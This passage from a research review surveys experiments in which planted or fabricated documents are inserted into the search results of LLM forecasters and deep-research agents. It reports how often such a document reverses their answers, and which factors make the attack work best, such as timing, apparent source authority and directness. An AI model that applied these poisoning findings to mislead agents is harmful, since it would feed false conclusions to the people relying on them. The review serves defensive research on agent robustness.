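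Wide reading also weakens the article's influence, which keeps the larger systems from doing even worse. When Zhang and Stadie made sure that every agent read the article, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposed stock forecasts, compared with 80% for a single search with the same three models. Most of the drop occurred inside each agent, where the article was one of about 22 passages instead of one of five. A single-search forecaster changed its decision in 60% of cases and an agent in 39%. Averaging the ten agents lowered this only to 34%, because they had all read the same article and averaging can cancel out only errors that differ between agents.

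In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) used a different task, in which models played households and company heads revising their economic expectations. Each piece of information had less weight when several arrived together, which fits dilution. Dilution may not fully explain the agents' behavior, however, because an agent that reads about a fine can search for more about it and may become less sure when it finds nothing.

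On the stock questions, Grok 4.20 was almost as easily swayed by the article when it read widely. The article reversed 97% of the forecasts it contradicted after a single search, 96% inside the AIA Forecaster and 93% inside the Grok system. The difference from the other models is too large to be chance, even though the figures for the two larger systems come from only 60 questions.

But the model may not always behave this way. On the prediction-market questions, the Grok system also ran on Grok 4.20, and the article reversed 33% of the forecasts it opposed on sports, 77% on politics and 69% on economics. All three are well below the single-search rates, which pool four models with similar overall rates. So on some kinds of question, Grok 4.20 apparently does give an article less weight when it is one of many.

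A lone opinion can also have too much influence when a system combines its own forecasts. While designing the AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues asked a model to read ten forecasts with their rationales and merge them into one. The merged forecast was slightly less accurate than a plain average, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.114. From the rationales, they judged that models were "prone to overemphasizing outlier opinions". This is a closer match to one source overriding the rest than the planted-article results are, because the model could see that most of the forecasts disagreed with the outlier.

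Alur and colleagues now use a supervising model that looks for disagreements and runs searches to settle them. Its forecast replaces the average only when its confidence is high. In Zhang and Stadie's runs, the supervisor sometimes identified the planted story as weakly sourced but rarely changed the forecast for that reason.

### Asking the models which articles are fabricated

The models might have followed the planted articles because nothing about them seemed suspicious. To test this, Zhang and Stadie showed a model each passage from 195 of the five-passage lists by itself. They gave the date and asked whether the passage was fabricated, without mentioning any forecast.

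| Model | Planted articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The models detected most of the invented news (first column), but they also treated a great deal of real news as suspect (second column). The real news all dated from after their training, so real and invented events were equally unfamiliar to them, and they could not look anything up in this test.

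A flag is weak evidence that an article is planted, because it is only about 2.1 times (98/46) as likely for a planted article as for a genuine one. If one of five passages is planted, a flagged passage has about a 35% chance of being the planted one (odds of 2.1 to 4). In an archive with one planted article per thousand, the chance would be about 0.2%. A filter that removed everything the models flagged would therefore discard much of the real news. Zhang and Stadie measured such losses when they tested filtering as a defense.

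When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. They can apparently judge which passage is the most doubtful, but not how doubtful a passage must be before they should reject it. An ordinary forecasting system is not told that one of its passages is false.

Little of this suspicion appears in the forecasts themselves. Zhang and Stadie had a model read the rationales from one of the single-search systems. The invented event was a stated reason for the forecast in 95% of them, and only 6% contained any doubt that it had happened. Evidently, the prompt's general advice to weigh the evidence critically did not lead the models to question a particular report.

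### What the planted article contradicted

In the dairy example, nine pages say that milk is harmless and one disagrees. Zhang and Stadie instead used the four genuine passages that ranked highest in the search, without choosing them to contradict the planted article. For the prediction-market questions, they also checked that each planted article was consistent with the genuine news of its period.

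In the forecasts that count toward the reversal rate, the planted article opposed the model's own earlier forecast. That forecast drew on the genuine news and on the model's trained-in knowledge, so it roughly summarizes the other evidence. But none of the other documents had to state that Disney had not been fined, and most of the time they probably didn't mention the invented event. In one further test, Zhang and Stadie did add an article that argued for the opposite outcome, but it was also planted, and with one article on each side, neither side had a majority.

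A model can reverse its forecast for good reason, so the 82% doesn't measure how often models made mistakes in reasoning. If a company has really just been fined $2.5 billion, it is reasonable to expect its shares to fall, even if every earlier article was positive. It is harder to say whether the model should have believed the report. As with the minister who may have resigned, that depends on how often such an outlet publishes false reports and whether other outlets would have covered the event by then. The Disney article had the same date as the forecast, so the lack of other coverage was only weak evidence against it.

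The results show that models rarely allow for the chance that a lone report is wrong. A forecaster who put that chance at one in three would have moved only part of the way toward the article's conclusion, and a firm first forecast would often not have reversed. Measuring directly whether one source overrides other evidence would require documents that contradict the article and an estimate of how much weight each one deserves.

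### Forecasts that change after genuine news

Real news improves models' forecasts on average, but not always. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested ten models on 150 prediction markets, at five dates in each market's life. Web search improved every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and for seven of the ten models on politics. GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the market prices on political questions without search, but with search its average squared error was 48% larger than the market's. These comparisons turn search on or off as a whole, so they can't show whether any one article caused the harm.

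Karkar and Chopra found similarly mixed results when they compared forecasts made with and without news snippets. Across all 150 questions, accuracy was 64% without the snippets and 62% with them. With the snippets, accuracy rose 12 points on finance and 7 on sports, but fell 14 on entertainment and 10 on technology. Each subject had only 25 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' rationales to see what had gone wrong. One case is a question from June 11, 2025, about whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be above 6,050 two days later, which it was not.

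Without news, the model had no figure for the index's current level, so it estimated the chance of a yes at several possible levels: about 10% if the index was at 5,800, 25% to 40% if it was a little below 6,000, and 50% to 65% if it had already reached 6,000. It gave the lower levels the most weight and answered no, with a 34% chance of yes.

The news given to the model reported that the index had just returned to about 6,000 and that several strategists had raised their year-end targets. The model calculated that the index now needed to rise only about 0.8%, described such a move as common over two days, and estimated the probability of one at 45% to 55%. It counted the raised targets as a "slight edge" for yes and gave a final forecast of 54%.

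Karkar and Chopra's explanation, recency bias, is only partly right. The latest headlines did outweigh the longer record, but learning the current level of the index was a good reason to raise the forecast, and the new figure lies within the range the model had already given for an index at 6,000. That range looks too high, though. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the index will rise by 0.8% or more over two days about 28% of the time. It will move that far in either direction about 57% of the time, so the model may have counted falls as well as rises. The upgrades then pushed the forecast higher still, although a target for December is weak evidence about the next two days.

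The paper's example of rumor overweighting is a question about tariffs on China. In the main text, the model's answer switches from no to yes, but the full rationales in the appendix, which may come from a different run, do not show that switch. There, the probability of a yes rises from 12% to 42%, so the answer remains no, which was correct. The model had read reports of recent increases to as much as 145%, which made a further rise past 150% seem more plausible, but it also listed legal and political obstacles to another increase.

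In both cases, several snippets pointed the same way and only the model's earlier view conflicted with them. Lu and Zhang noticed something similar in their runs without planted articles, where their forecaster was badly wrong on some questions for which the genuine coverage was misleading. One such question involved a reported letter of apology from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to Donald Trump. They suspect the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence.

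*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) mentions preliminary tests in which models tended to change their forecasts more when they read opposing news articles. Expert forecasters, by contrast, usually make small changes.

But there is also evidence of models reacting too little. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 1,613 pairs, each made up of a forecasting question and a real news item. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the average forecast on Metaculus, a site where people publish predictions. The models, all small and open, generally changed their forecasts less than people did. Giving the models every news item since the question opened, instead of only the latest, did not help, and it made the larger models' forecasts move in the same direction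 as people's less often.

The design may explain part of the difference from the planted-article results. These models received only a short headline and answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change of two or three percentage points. Most real headlines also contain much less information about the outcome than an article written to settle the question.

A model's forecast may also be steadier when the model can see what many other people think. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models prediction market data along with news sources, and most models kept their forecasts close to the market's. On events that did happen, they were often more cautious than the market. None of these experiments tested whether seeing a market price would keep one dramatic article from swaying a model's forecast.

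## Research agents that prefer a stated answer to assembled records

In most of the forecasting tests, nothing in the genuine news contradicted the planted article. *DRNoise* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks in which the other documents do contradict a planted article, but only when several are read together. For each task, the researchers wrote two chains of business records that each imply the correct answer, though no single record states it. They then added one short article that states a wrong answer outright.

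An agent worked on every task twice, once with the article in its document collection and once without it. The question, the records and a large background collection stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of answers comes from the article, including its effect on the agent's later searches.

### Choosing a supplier

In one task, a research agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certification on March 31, 2024, and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The right answer is Brindle Components.

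One chain starts with a purchasing department's directory, which lists Brindle as vendor V-73, Orison Fabrication as V-18 and Tern Alloy as V-44. Other records show when each certification expires, which vendor each shipment belongs to, and when each shipment was due and when it arrived. The agent must match the codes to the names, drop any supplier without a current certification, and compare due and arrival times for the rest. The other chain leads to the same answer through different records. It starts with an accounts payable table, in which account AC-204 pays Brindle and AC-771 pays Orison, and continues with payment, certification and gate records.

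The added article comes from an invented trade publication called ProcurementPulse. It says that Orison met both conditions but gives no expiry date or delivery times. Believing it over the records requires assuming that two departments' paperwork was wrong in ways that happened to agree.

Refuting the article takes less work than finding the answer. A single late shipment or an expired certificate rules Orison out. To establish that Brindle is the answer, the agent must know that it has seen all of Brindle's March shipments and that every other candidate fails. An agent that can't work out the answer may therefore still be able to discover that the article is wrong.

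### Accuracy with and without the article

The agent could take up to 100 steps and had one search tool, which returned short extracts from five documents at a time. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often the agent switched to the article's answer on tasks that it got right without the article.

| Model | Correct without the article | Correct with it | Switched to the article's answer |
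|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points because it had few correct answers to begin with. Among the other models, baseline accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted the article. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate without the article, but GPT-5.4 kept many more of its correct answers when it was added.

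The last column resembles the reversal rate in the forecasting experiments but is stricter. It starts from answers known to be right and counts only switches to the article's wrong answer, so random variation between runs adds little. The exception is the ten yes-or-no tasks, where any wrong answer matches the article's. Excluding them hardly matters, since at least 62 of the 71 other correct answers switched in one GPT-5.4 run. In the same run, the agent also gave the article's answer on all 19 tasks it had failed without the article, but in those cases there was no correct conclusion to override.

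The result also held with another agent program and another kind of search. With GPT-5.4, MiroFlow's score fell from 70% to 22%. When the researchers replaced vector search with word matching, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks without the article, and it changed its answer on all 23 with it.

### Searches that stop early

GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the article and 4.5 with it. Every run with the article still returned at least one true record, but the agent clearly saw less of the evidence. Without the article, it retrieved a complete chain on 45 tasks and solved 81, so it doesn't always need a complete chain. With the article, it retrieved a complete chain on only 16.

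An agent can end up with the article's answer either because it never found a record that refutes the article or because it found one and didn't use it. If *r* is the chance that it finds a refutation before it stops, then

P(false answer) = (1 − *r*) × P(false answer | no refutation found) + *r* × P(false answer | refutation found)

The researchers chose three GPT-5.4 runs to illustrate different cases and read them closely. In one run, the agent had to find a code name. Its first two searches returned the same five documents: the article, which gave the name as Silver Larch, and four records that fit either Silver Larch or the correct name, Blue Heron. The agent then stopped searching and answered Silver Larch. That was a fair guess from what it had read, because only the article favored either name. Its mistake was to stop searching, since two more searches had been enough in the run without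 the article.

Another task asked for a branch that met several conditions, including a working storage battery. The article gave Brookmere as the answer. The agent retrieved a record showing that Brookmere's battery was under maintenance, but still answered Brookmere.

The remaining run was a supplier task like the one above. By the seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions. It also had a record showing that a shipment from Rook Machining, the supplier recommended in the article, was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, and the agent still answered Rook. Without the article, it had solved the same task in five searches, so a short search doesn't explain this error. The Brookmere and Rook answers are both overrides, even judged only by the records the agent had already read.

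*DRNoise* also includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose that refuting the article takes *m* steps, each of which needs another search. Before each step, the agent has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting the article. It gets through all the steps with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*, so

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

With *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 4, this is 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%. An agent that continues 70% of the time at each step, and never makes a mistake once it has the records, still gives the wrong answer in about three cases out of four. If one search were enough, the figure would be 30%. A bigger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops before using up its current one.

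This version assumes that every search makes progress. The paper's more general formula allows for searches that turn up nothing useful. If only half of all searches make progress, the risk in the same example rises to about 92%, even with unlimited searches. However, the formula assumes the worst case, in which an agent that stops early always accepts the article. The researchers didn't estimate *s* or *m* for any real agent, so the closeness of 76% to GPT-5.4's 80% is a coincidence. The model does show that high accuracy without the article doesn't guarantee accuracy with it, even if every record remains available.

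In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) report figures that can be used to estimate how much each kind of failure contributes, though for much smaller models. Their questions require an agent to follow a link between Wikipedia articles, and one passage states the right answer. When they added a single passage with a false answer, agents that retrieved the true passage switched to the false answer on 27% to 39% of the questions they had previously got right. Agents that missed the true passage switched on 52% to 66%.

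One of these agents, based on Qwen2.5-7B, retrieved the true passage 53% of the time. Its overall rate is therefore about

0.47 × 52% + 0.53 × 39% ≈ 45%

In a little under half of those failures, the agent had retrieved the true passage. The shares for the two other agents are 47% and 55%. Yang and colleagues conclude that search agents "weigh evidence well once they have it", which fits their runs with many copies of the false claim better than these runs, which had only one false passage. There was also only one true passage, so there was no majority to override, but the true passage was the primary source and the false one gave no support for its claim.

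Agents can also stop early without having seen a false document. *CAVEAT* (2026) had agents shop in an online store where the best product could be many pages down. In all 50 of its failed attempts on the hard version, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages and chose a product that met the stated requirements but wasn't the best one.

### When the true answer is equally direct

The article in *DRNoise* is false, but it is also the only document that states an answer. To separate these two properties, *DRNoise* replaced one of the chains of records with a report that states the correct answer. With the article still present, GPT-5.4 then got 63 of the 100 tasks right, up from 12 in the same baseline run, and the share of correct answers that switched fell from 84% to 36%.

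So a large part of the article's influence came from its directness, but not all of it. On 29 of the 81 tasks, the agent still gave the article's answer when an equally direct report and a whole chain of records contradicted it.

In another test, the researchers gave the model all the original records at once, so it didn't have to search. GPT-5.4 answered all 100 tasks correctly without the article and 91 with it. Since it made only nine mistakes with the article, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched in the ordinary run. The model can evidently reject the article when it has the full set of records. But the test doesn't prove that early stopping caused the earlier failures on those tasks, because supplying the records also spared the model from having to think of the right queries and pick out the relevant records from its search results.

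A document that states an answer directly is also easier to retrieve. The ProcurementPulse article repeats the question almost word for word, so its vector should lie very close to the question's. The directory of vendor codes shares hardly any wording with the question, although it is necessary to the answer. With vector search, GPT-5.4 retrieved the false article on all 100 tasks.

Short documents may have a further advantage. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that search models scored a sentence containing the evidence higher when it stood alone than when the rest of its document followed it. According to the paper, this is because a single vector has to represent the whole text, so the other content dilutes the useful sentence.

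*Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that search agents sometimes answer a question with the correct answer to a neighboring one. A hyper-local report could easily cause this error, because it may plainly state the shortage rate for one town, while the agent would have to work out the national rate from several tables.

Preferring a stated answer can make an agent more accurate. GPT-5.4 combined a dozen records correctly only 82% of the time, so if published summaries of this kind were right 95% of the time, an agent that copied them would be more accurate on average than one that combined the records itself. Training may well teach this preference. Yang and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for correct answers, on collections without planted falsehoods, teaches them to answer from the first passage that states one. In their tests, an agent trained this way adopted false answers slightly more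 often than the model it was built from.

An agent can treat the summary as a candidate answer and look for a record that rules it out, which takes less work than deriving the answer from scratch and is safer than copying the summary. Even if trade publications are usually accurate, the agent has no reason to keep believing one after reading that the shipment was late.

The researchers also changed the apparent source of the claim. When it came from an official audit report, GPT-5.4 switched 83% of its correct answers, almost the same as with the trade article. When it came from an anonymous forum post in hedged language, the agent still switched 54%. It gave the forum post less weight, but we can't tell whether that was because of the anonymity or the hedging. Even 54% is much too high, because a vague remark from a stranger should have very little weight against two sets of company records.

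### False conclusions in long reports

The questions in *DRNoise* have short answers, such as a name or a date. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write full reports. Their program, MisKnow-Agent, generated a false conclusion for each of 100 research questions and wrote documents to support it. They ran two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely quoted or disputed it.

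Without the documents, no report adopted a false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% did.

The zero is less informative than it looks, because the false conclusions are so specific that no agent would reach them by chance. One is about Gaussian, a program for calculating the properties of molecules. According to the planted documents, a new version has a setting called "isotropic_field" that improves the accuracy of certain simulations by at least 17.3%, and 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it. An agent that repeats this in its report has accepted a made-up claim, but unlike the agents in *DRNoise*, it hasn't necessarily given up a correct conclusion.

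The table shows the adoption rate averaged over the six combinations of system and model. The runs in every row except the first used up to three documents.

| What Zhu and colleagues varied | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Number of documents | one 54.7%, two 59.5%, three 61.0%, four 60.3%, five 58.3% |
| Place in the search results | front 66.2%, ordered by relevance 65.5%, back 64.5% |
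| Stage of entry | first search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Authority of the institution | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | academic paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |

Adding more planted documents after the first had little further effect. Their rank in the search results also made almost no difference, but the lists had only about ten items and the agent received the planted documents every time. Ranking a document low enough to keep it off the list would still protect the agent.

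The timing of the misleading documents mattered most. In the last condition, the researchers let the agent finish its research undisturbed and then added the documents to the end of its final search results. Zhu and colleagues suggest that earlier documents have less effect because later research can challenge them or crowd them out. The two systems' results support this. WebThinker condenses what it reads into a memory and writes its report section by section, whereas DeerFlow passes retrieved documents along mostly intact. When the documents arrived with the first search, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports and DeerFlow in 53.3%. When they arrived just before writing, the figures were 87.7% and 83.3%. WebThinker seems to lose some misleading documents during its research, rather than being better at rejecting them.

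Part of the difference between stages may arise simply because the agent was certain to receive documents added to the final results, but received those available during later searches only if one of its queries matched them.

The comparison of institutions mostly isolates the effect of the apparent publisher, because the researchers told the document-writing model to change the publisher but not the quality of the writing. In the comparison of styles, however, the papers were supposed to run to 1,200 words or more, with methods and numerical results, and the posts to 300 at most. The 23.5-point gap between them may be due to length and detail as much as to academic appearance.

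As in the forecasting experiments, the overall rate at which a system adopts a planted conclusion depends on both finding the document and following it. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved a planted document in 94% of runs and followed it in 81% of those, or 76% overall. WebThinker retrieved one in 72% of runs and followed it in 76% of those, or 55% overall. Most of the gap between the systems therefore came from retrieval. With Qwen3.5-397B, both systems nearly always found a planted document, but DeerFlow followed it in 62% of those runs and WebThinker in 51%.

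Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It was far more sensitive to the source than the open systems were, adopting the conclusion in only 8% of reports when the three documents came from obscure institutions. The researchers couldn't insert documents into its web search, so they supplied them as local files. People who attach a file usually want the system to rely on it, so these rates are hard to compare with rates for documents an agent finds itself.

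The language models could recognize the planted documents as false. Five models, including the three that ran the research systems, checked each document using web search, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five judged false. The models were therefore unanimous because of how the documents were selected, and the paper doesn't report how often they would reject a genuine document. Even so, the models rejected these documents when asked about them directly but often relied on them in their reports.

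### Contradiction, silence and a true majority

The two experiments differ in the evidence against the planted document. In *DRNoise*, the records always contradict the article. Zhu and colleagues checked by hand that all the conclusions in their planted documents were false. They counted a conclusion as false if reliable evidence contradicted it, or if the thing it described was missing from a record that should have listed it. They don't report adoption rates separately for these two cases.

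The Gaussian setting, for example, would not appear in the program's documentation, but nobody has published a statement that it doesn't exist. An agent could read dozens of good sources without finding one that contradicts the claim that it exists.

As with the unconfirmed report of a minister's resignation, a lack of corroboration can still be evidence against the claim. If 92% of research groups used the setting, many other papers should mention it. An agent that adopts the Gaussian claim has therefore probably given the planted documents too much weight. To avoid this, it would have to notice what its searches didn't find, which is harder than noticing a contradiction.

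*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with invented consumer brands. A cautionary prompt made agents do more independent checking, but agents that had already accepted a brand rarely dropped it, possibly because independent pages contain nothing about a brand that doesn't exist, so checking them gives no reason to reject it.

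*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) comes closer than *DRNoise* or MisKnow-Agent to reproducing the dairy example, in which several pages plainly state one answer and a lone page states another. Shah and Ozgur generated four small artificial webs, with 15,476 articles on invented events, so that models could not rely on knowledge from training. They then placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. Across 587 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the accuracy of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. People who answered 50 of the questions with the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

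In the worked example, at least four articles on different sites give the maximum penalty under a fictional law as $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and claims, citing an unpublished review, that the lower figure comes from an early draft. GPT-4o read only this article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the same wrong answer.

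Those GPT-5 runs are clear cases of override, since the agent had read the agreeing sources and still followed the lone dissenter. Shah and Ozgur don't report how common such runs were, and their accuracy figures count every wrong answer, not just those that match the false article. Unlike in most of the *DRNoise* failures, the false article didn't shorten the search. GPT-5 made 6.6 tool calls per question with it and 6.5 without, probably because the true articles appeared directly below the false one in the results. The agent only needed to open a few more pages and compare them, rather than assemble a chain of records.

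## What gives a single document its weight

The planted-document experiments show that models can follow one document over several others, but they don't explain why. Directness may be part of the reason, as in *DRNoise*. Researchers have tested several other explanations, mostly one at a time and seldom with a real majority of documents contradicting the single one.

### Relevance and reliability

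A document is relevant if it addresses the question, and reliable if its claims tend to be true. Models may respond mainly to relevance. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found early evidence for this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected passages from real web pages on both sides of contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, then gave a model one passage supporting yes and one supporting no. The model had to answer using only those two. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, and its win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer the passage supported.

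For four of the five models, all but GPT-4, the model's answer agreed more often with passages whose vectors were closer to the question's vector. A passage's readability made no difference.

Wan and colleagues then edited the passages that supported a yes answer. Adding the line "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had no effect or lowered it.

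The experiment doesn't show that models ignore reliability, because the researchers had removed web addresses and publication dates, leaving the models no source to judge. Ignoring the added references may also be good judgment, since a language model wrote them and they don't make a passage more trustworthy. Relevance deserves some weight too, because a passage about sweeteners in general should have a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than a passage about aspartame. The gain from repeating the question is harder to defend, since the added line contains no evidence.

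Triedman and Shmatikov (*MILLSTONE*, 2025) object that the wording of the questions may have pushed the models toward one answer. That could distort the comparison between passages supporting yes and passages supporting no, but it can't explain the effect of the edits, because the question was the same before and after.

According to *AuthorityBench* (2026), research on how models judge retrieved documents first focused on relevance and later on the credibility of the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates credibility by using conflicting facts that are equally plausible, so only the source gives a reason to prefer one. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with evidence from either an authoritative source or an anonymous post. The models reported more confidence with the authoritative source but answered less accurately,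 even though both versions of the evidence contained the correct answer.

So models do respond to the apparent source, as *DRNoise* and Zhu and colleagues also found, and the 2024 result no longer holds in its simple form. But they may be responding to something other than the source's reliability. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people rated vague New Age statements as more credible when they were attributed to a scientist than to a spiritual leader, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Language models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and question format. When the researchers rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary, the models' preference moved back toward the scientist, mostly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell.

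The models were apparently rating how well the speaker suited the words, which is closer to relevance than to reliability. If they treat news the same way, they may rate an account of a shortage in one town as more credible because it appeared in that town's newspaper, even when the question is about the whole country. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the statements were meaningless and no rating of them could be correct.

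### How much a stated number counts

A model might give each item in its input similar weight, regardless of how much evidence it is based on. A sentence summarizing a survey of 2,000 pharmacies would then count about as much as a paragraph about a single town.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested something like this with coin tosses. A model learned about a coin either from a written-out list of tosses or from a sentence giving the numbers of heads and tails. Sixty-four tosses are the same evidence in both forms. Someone with no prior view of the coin who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should put the chance of heads on the next toss at

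(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 50%, but a belief formed from forty tosses should change much less when new ones arrive. To measure this resistance, Li and colleagues added *m* new tosses, usually 16, and asked for a new estimate. Let *a* be how strongly the new estimate depends on the old share of heads, and *S* how strongly it depends on the new share. The old evidence is then worth *w* new tosses, where

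*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the old share should have four times the influence of the new share, so *w* should be 64.

In the three smallest models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the stated count hardly mattered. Raising it from 8 to 64 multiplied the weight by between 0.7 and 3.5, when it should have multiplied it by 8. In at least one case, then, the larger sample counted for less.

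The next table shows what 64 old tosses were worth in five larger models. The correct value is 64 in every case. The researchers asked for the estimate both as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the chance of heads on the next toss.

| Model | Next 100: tosses written out | Next 100: count stated | Next toss: tosses written out | Next toss: count stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
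| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models didn't give weights closer to 64, and a stated count could get far too much or far too little weight. Written reasoning did help. When three of the models wrote down the counts and added them up before answering, they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or stated as a count. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came near 64 with both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the stated count only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

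The layout of the text mattered too. New tosses on a line of their own changed the prediction for the next toss, but the same tosses at the end of the old line had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers could test this.

Nobody has tested whether these results carry over to documents. If they do, a model may give the pharmacy survey only a small part of the weight that its sample of 2,000 warrants. Suppose a model reads the survey's figure of 20%, then a report of four empty pharmacies in one town. Even if it wrongly treats those four as a random sample, its estimate should rise only to 404/2,004, or 20.2%. If it weighs the survey as though it covered 30 pharmacies, roughly the weight the smallest models gave a stated count, the estimate rises to 10/34, or 29%. That is too high but still far below half. To conclude that most of the country's pharmacies have run out, the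 model would also have to treat the town as typical.

Some results point the other way. A few of the larger models gave a stated count too much weight, and new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when they were given as a count as when they were written out. On that evidence, a compact statistic could have more influence than a list of individual cases.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested language models on real findings from biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* A model estimated the probability of a hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. It then saw up to 16 related results, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. The researchers compared the changes in the model's odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. The slope of this comparison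 is 1 if the changes were the right size on average, and lower if they were too large.

Qwen3-30B had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its changes were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. Only a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on this task had a slope they couldn't distinguish from 1, at 0.89. Both commercial models ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their probabilities scored no better overall than always answering 50%.

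A general tendency to overreact would help explain why one article can reverse a forecast, but it doesn't explain why a single case would outweigh an aggregate. In the drug data, Claude Opus 5 instead gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements that biologists had ranked as more relevant. However, those summaries bore only indirectly on the hypothesis, whereas a national survey bears directly on a question about the whole country.

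Models also have trouble explaining what a sample size means. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) evaluated model-written reports on racial disparities in California sentencing. A language model judge gave the reports an overall score of 0.71 out of 1, and people gave them 0.76. For putting the sample size in context, the model judge's scores were below 0.50 and people's were below 0.61 for every statistical method the reports covered.

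Giving a model relevant figures can make its answers worse. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked models whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise above 130% of their recent level in a given 30-day period. The paper scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that the model predicted. GPT-4o scored 0.333 when given only the country and the dates. Adding the number of violent events and protests in each of three earlier months lowered its score to 0.168 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.374 to 0.252. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, scored 0.402 without being given the country.

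The regression had information that the language models lacked, although Nemkova describes this as the same data put to better use. The regression had learned from earlier months in each country, and its eleven inputs included recent deaths, which the language models never saw. The drop in the language models' own scores is more informative than this comparison. Nemkova suggests that they couldn't interpret the counts, because 200 events in three months mean something different in Myanmar, where fighting is constant, than in South Sudan, where it comes in bursts. A local story can be understood without knowing what is normal for the country, which may be one of its advantages over a statistic.

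### The taxi-cab problem

Without the counts, Llama-3.3-70B predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage, but only 53 of them (25%) had one. The model seems to have based its predictions on the kind of country rather than on how often escalations happen there.

This looks like base-rate neglect. A standard example is the taxi-cab problem. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab hits someone at night, and a witness says it was blue. In tests, the witness identified each color correctly 80% of the time. Many people conclude that there is an 80% chance the cab was blue.

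Imagine 100 such accidents, with each cab equally likely to be involved. Fifteen involve a blue cab, and the witness calls 12 of these blue. The other 85 involve a green cab, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of them blue. Of the 29 cabs that the witness calls blue, 12 really are, so the probability is 12/29, or 41%. In odds:

(15 / 85) × (80% / 20%) = 12 / 17

The answer of 80% ignores the 15/85 base rate. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, traces the classic demonstrations of this mistake to Kahneman and Tversky (1973) and Bar-Hillel (1980), and notes that Koehler (1996) disputed how general it is.

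A model that follows one dramatic report may look like someone who believes the witness. For the two mistakes to be the same, all of the following would have to be true:

1. A general rate, or something that works like one, counts against the report.
2. The report is about the same case as the question.
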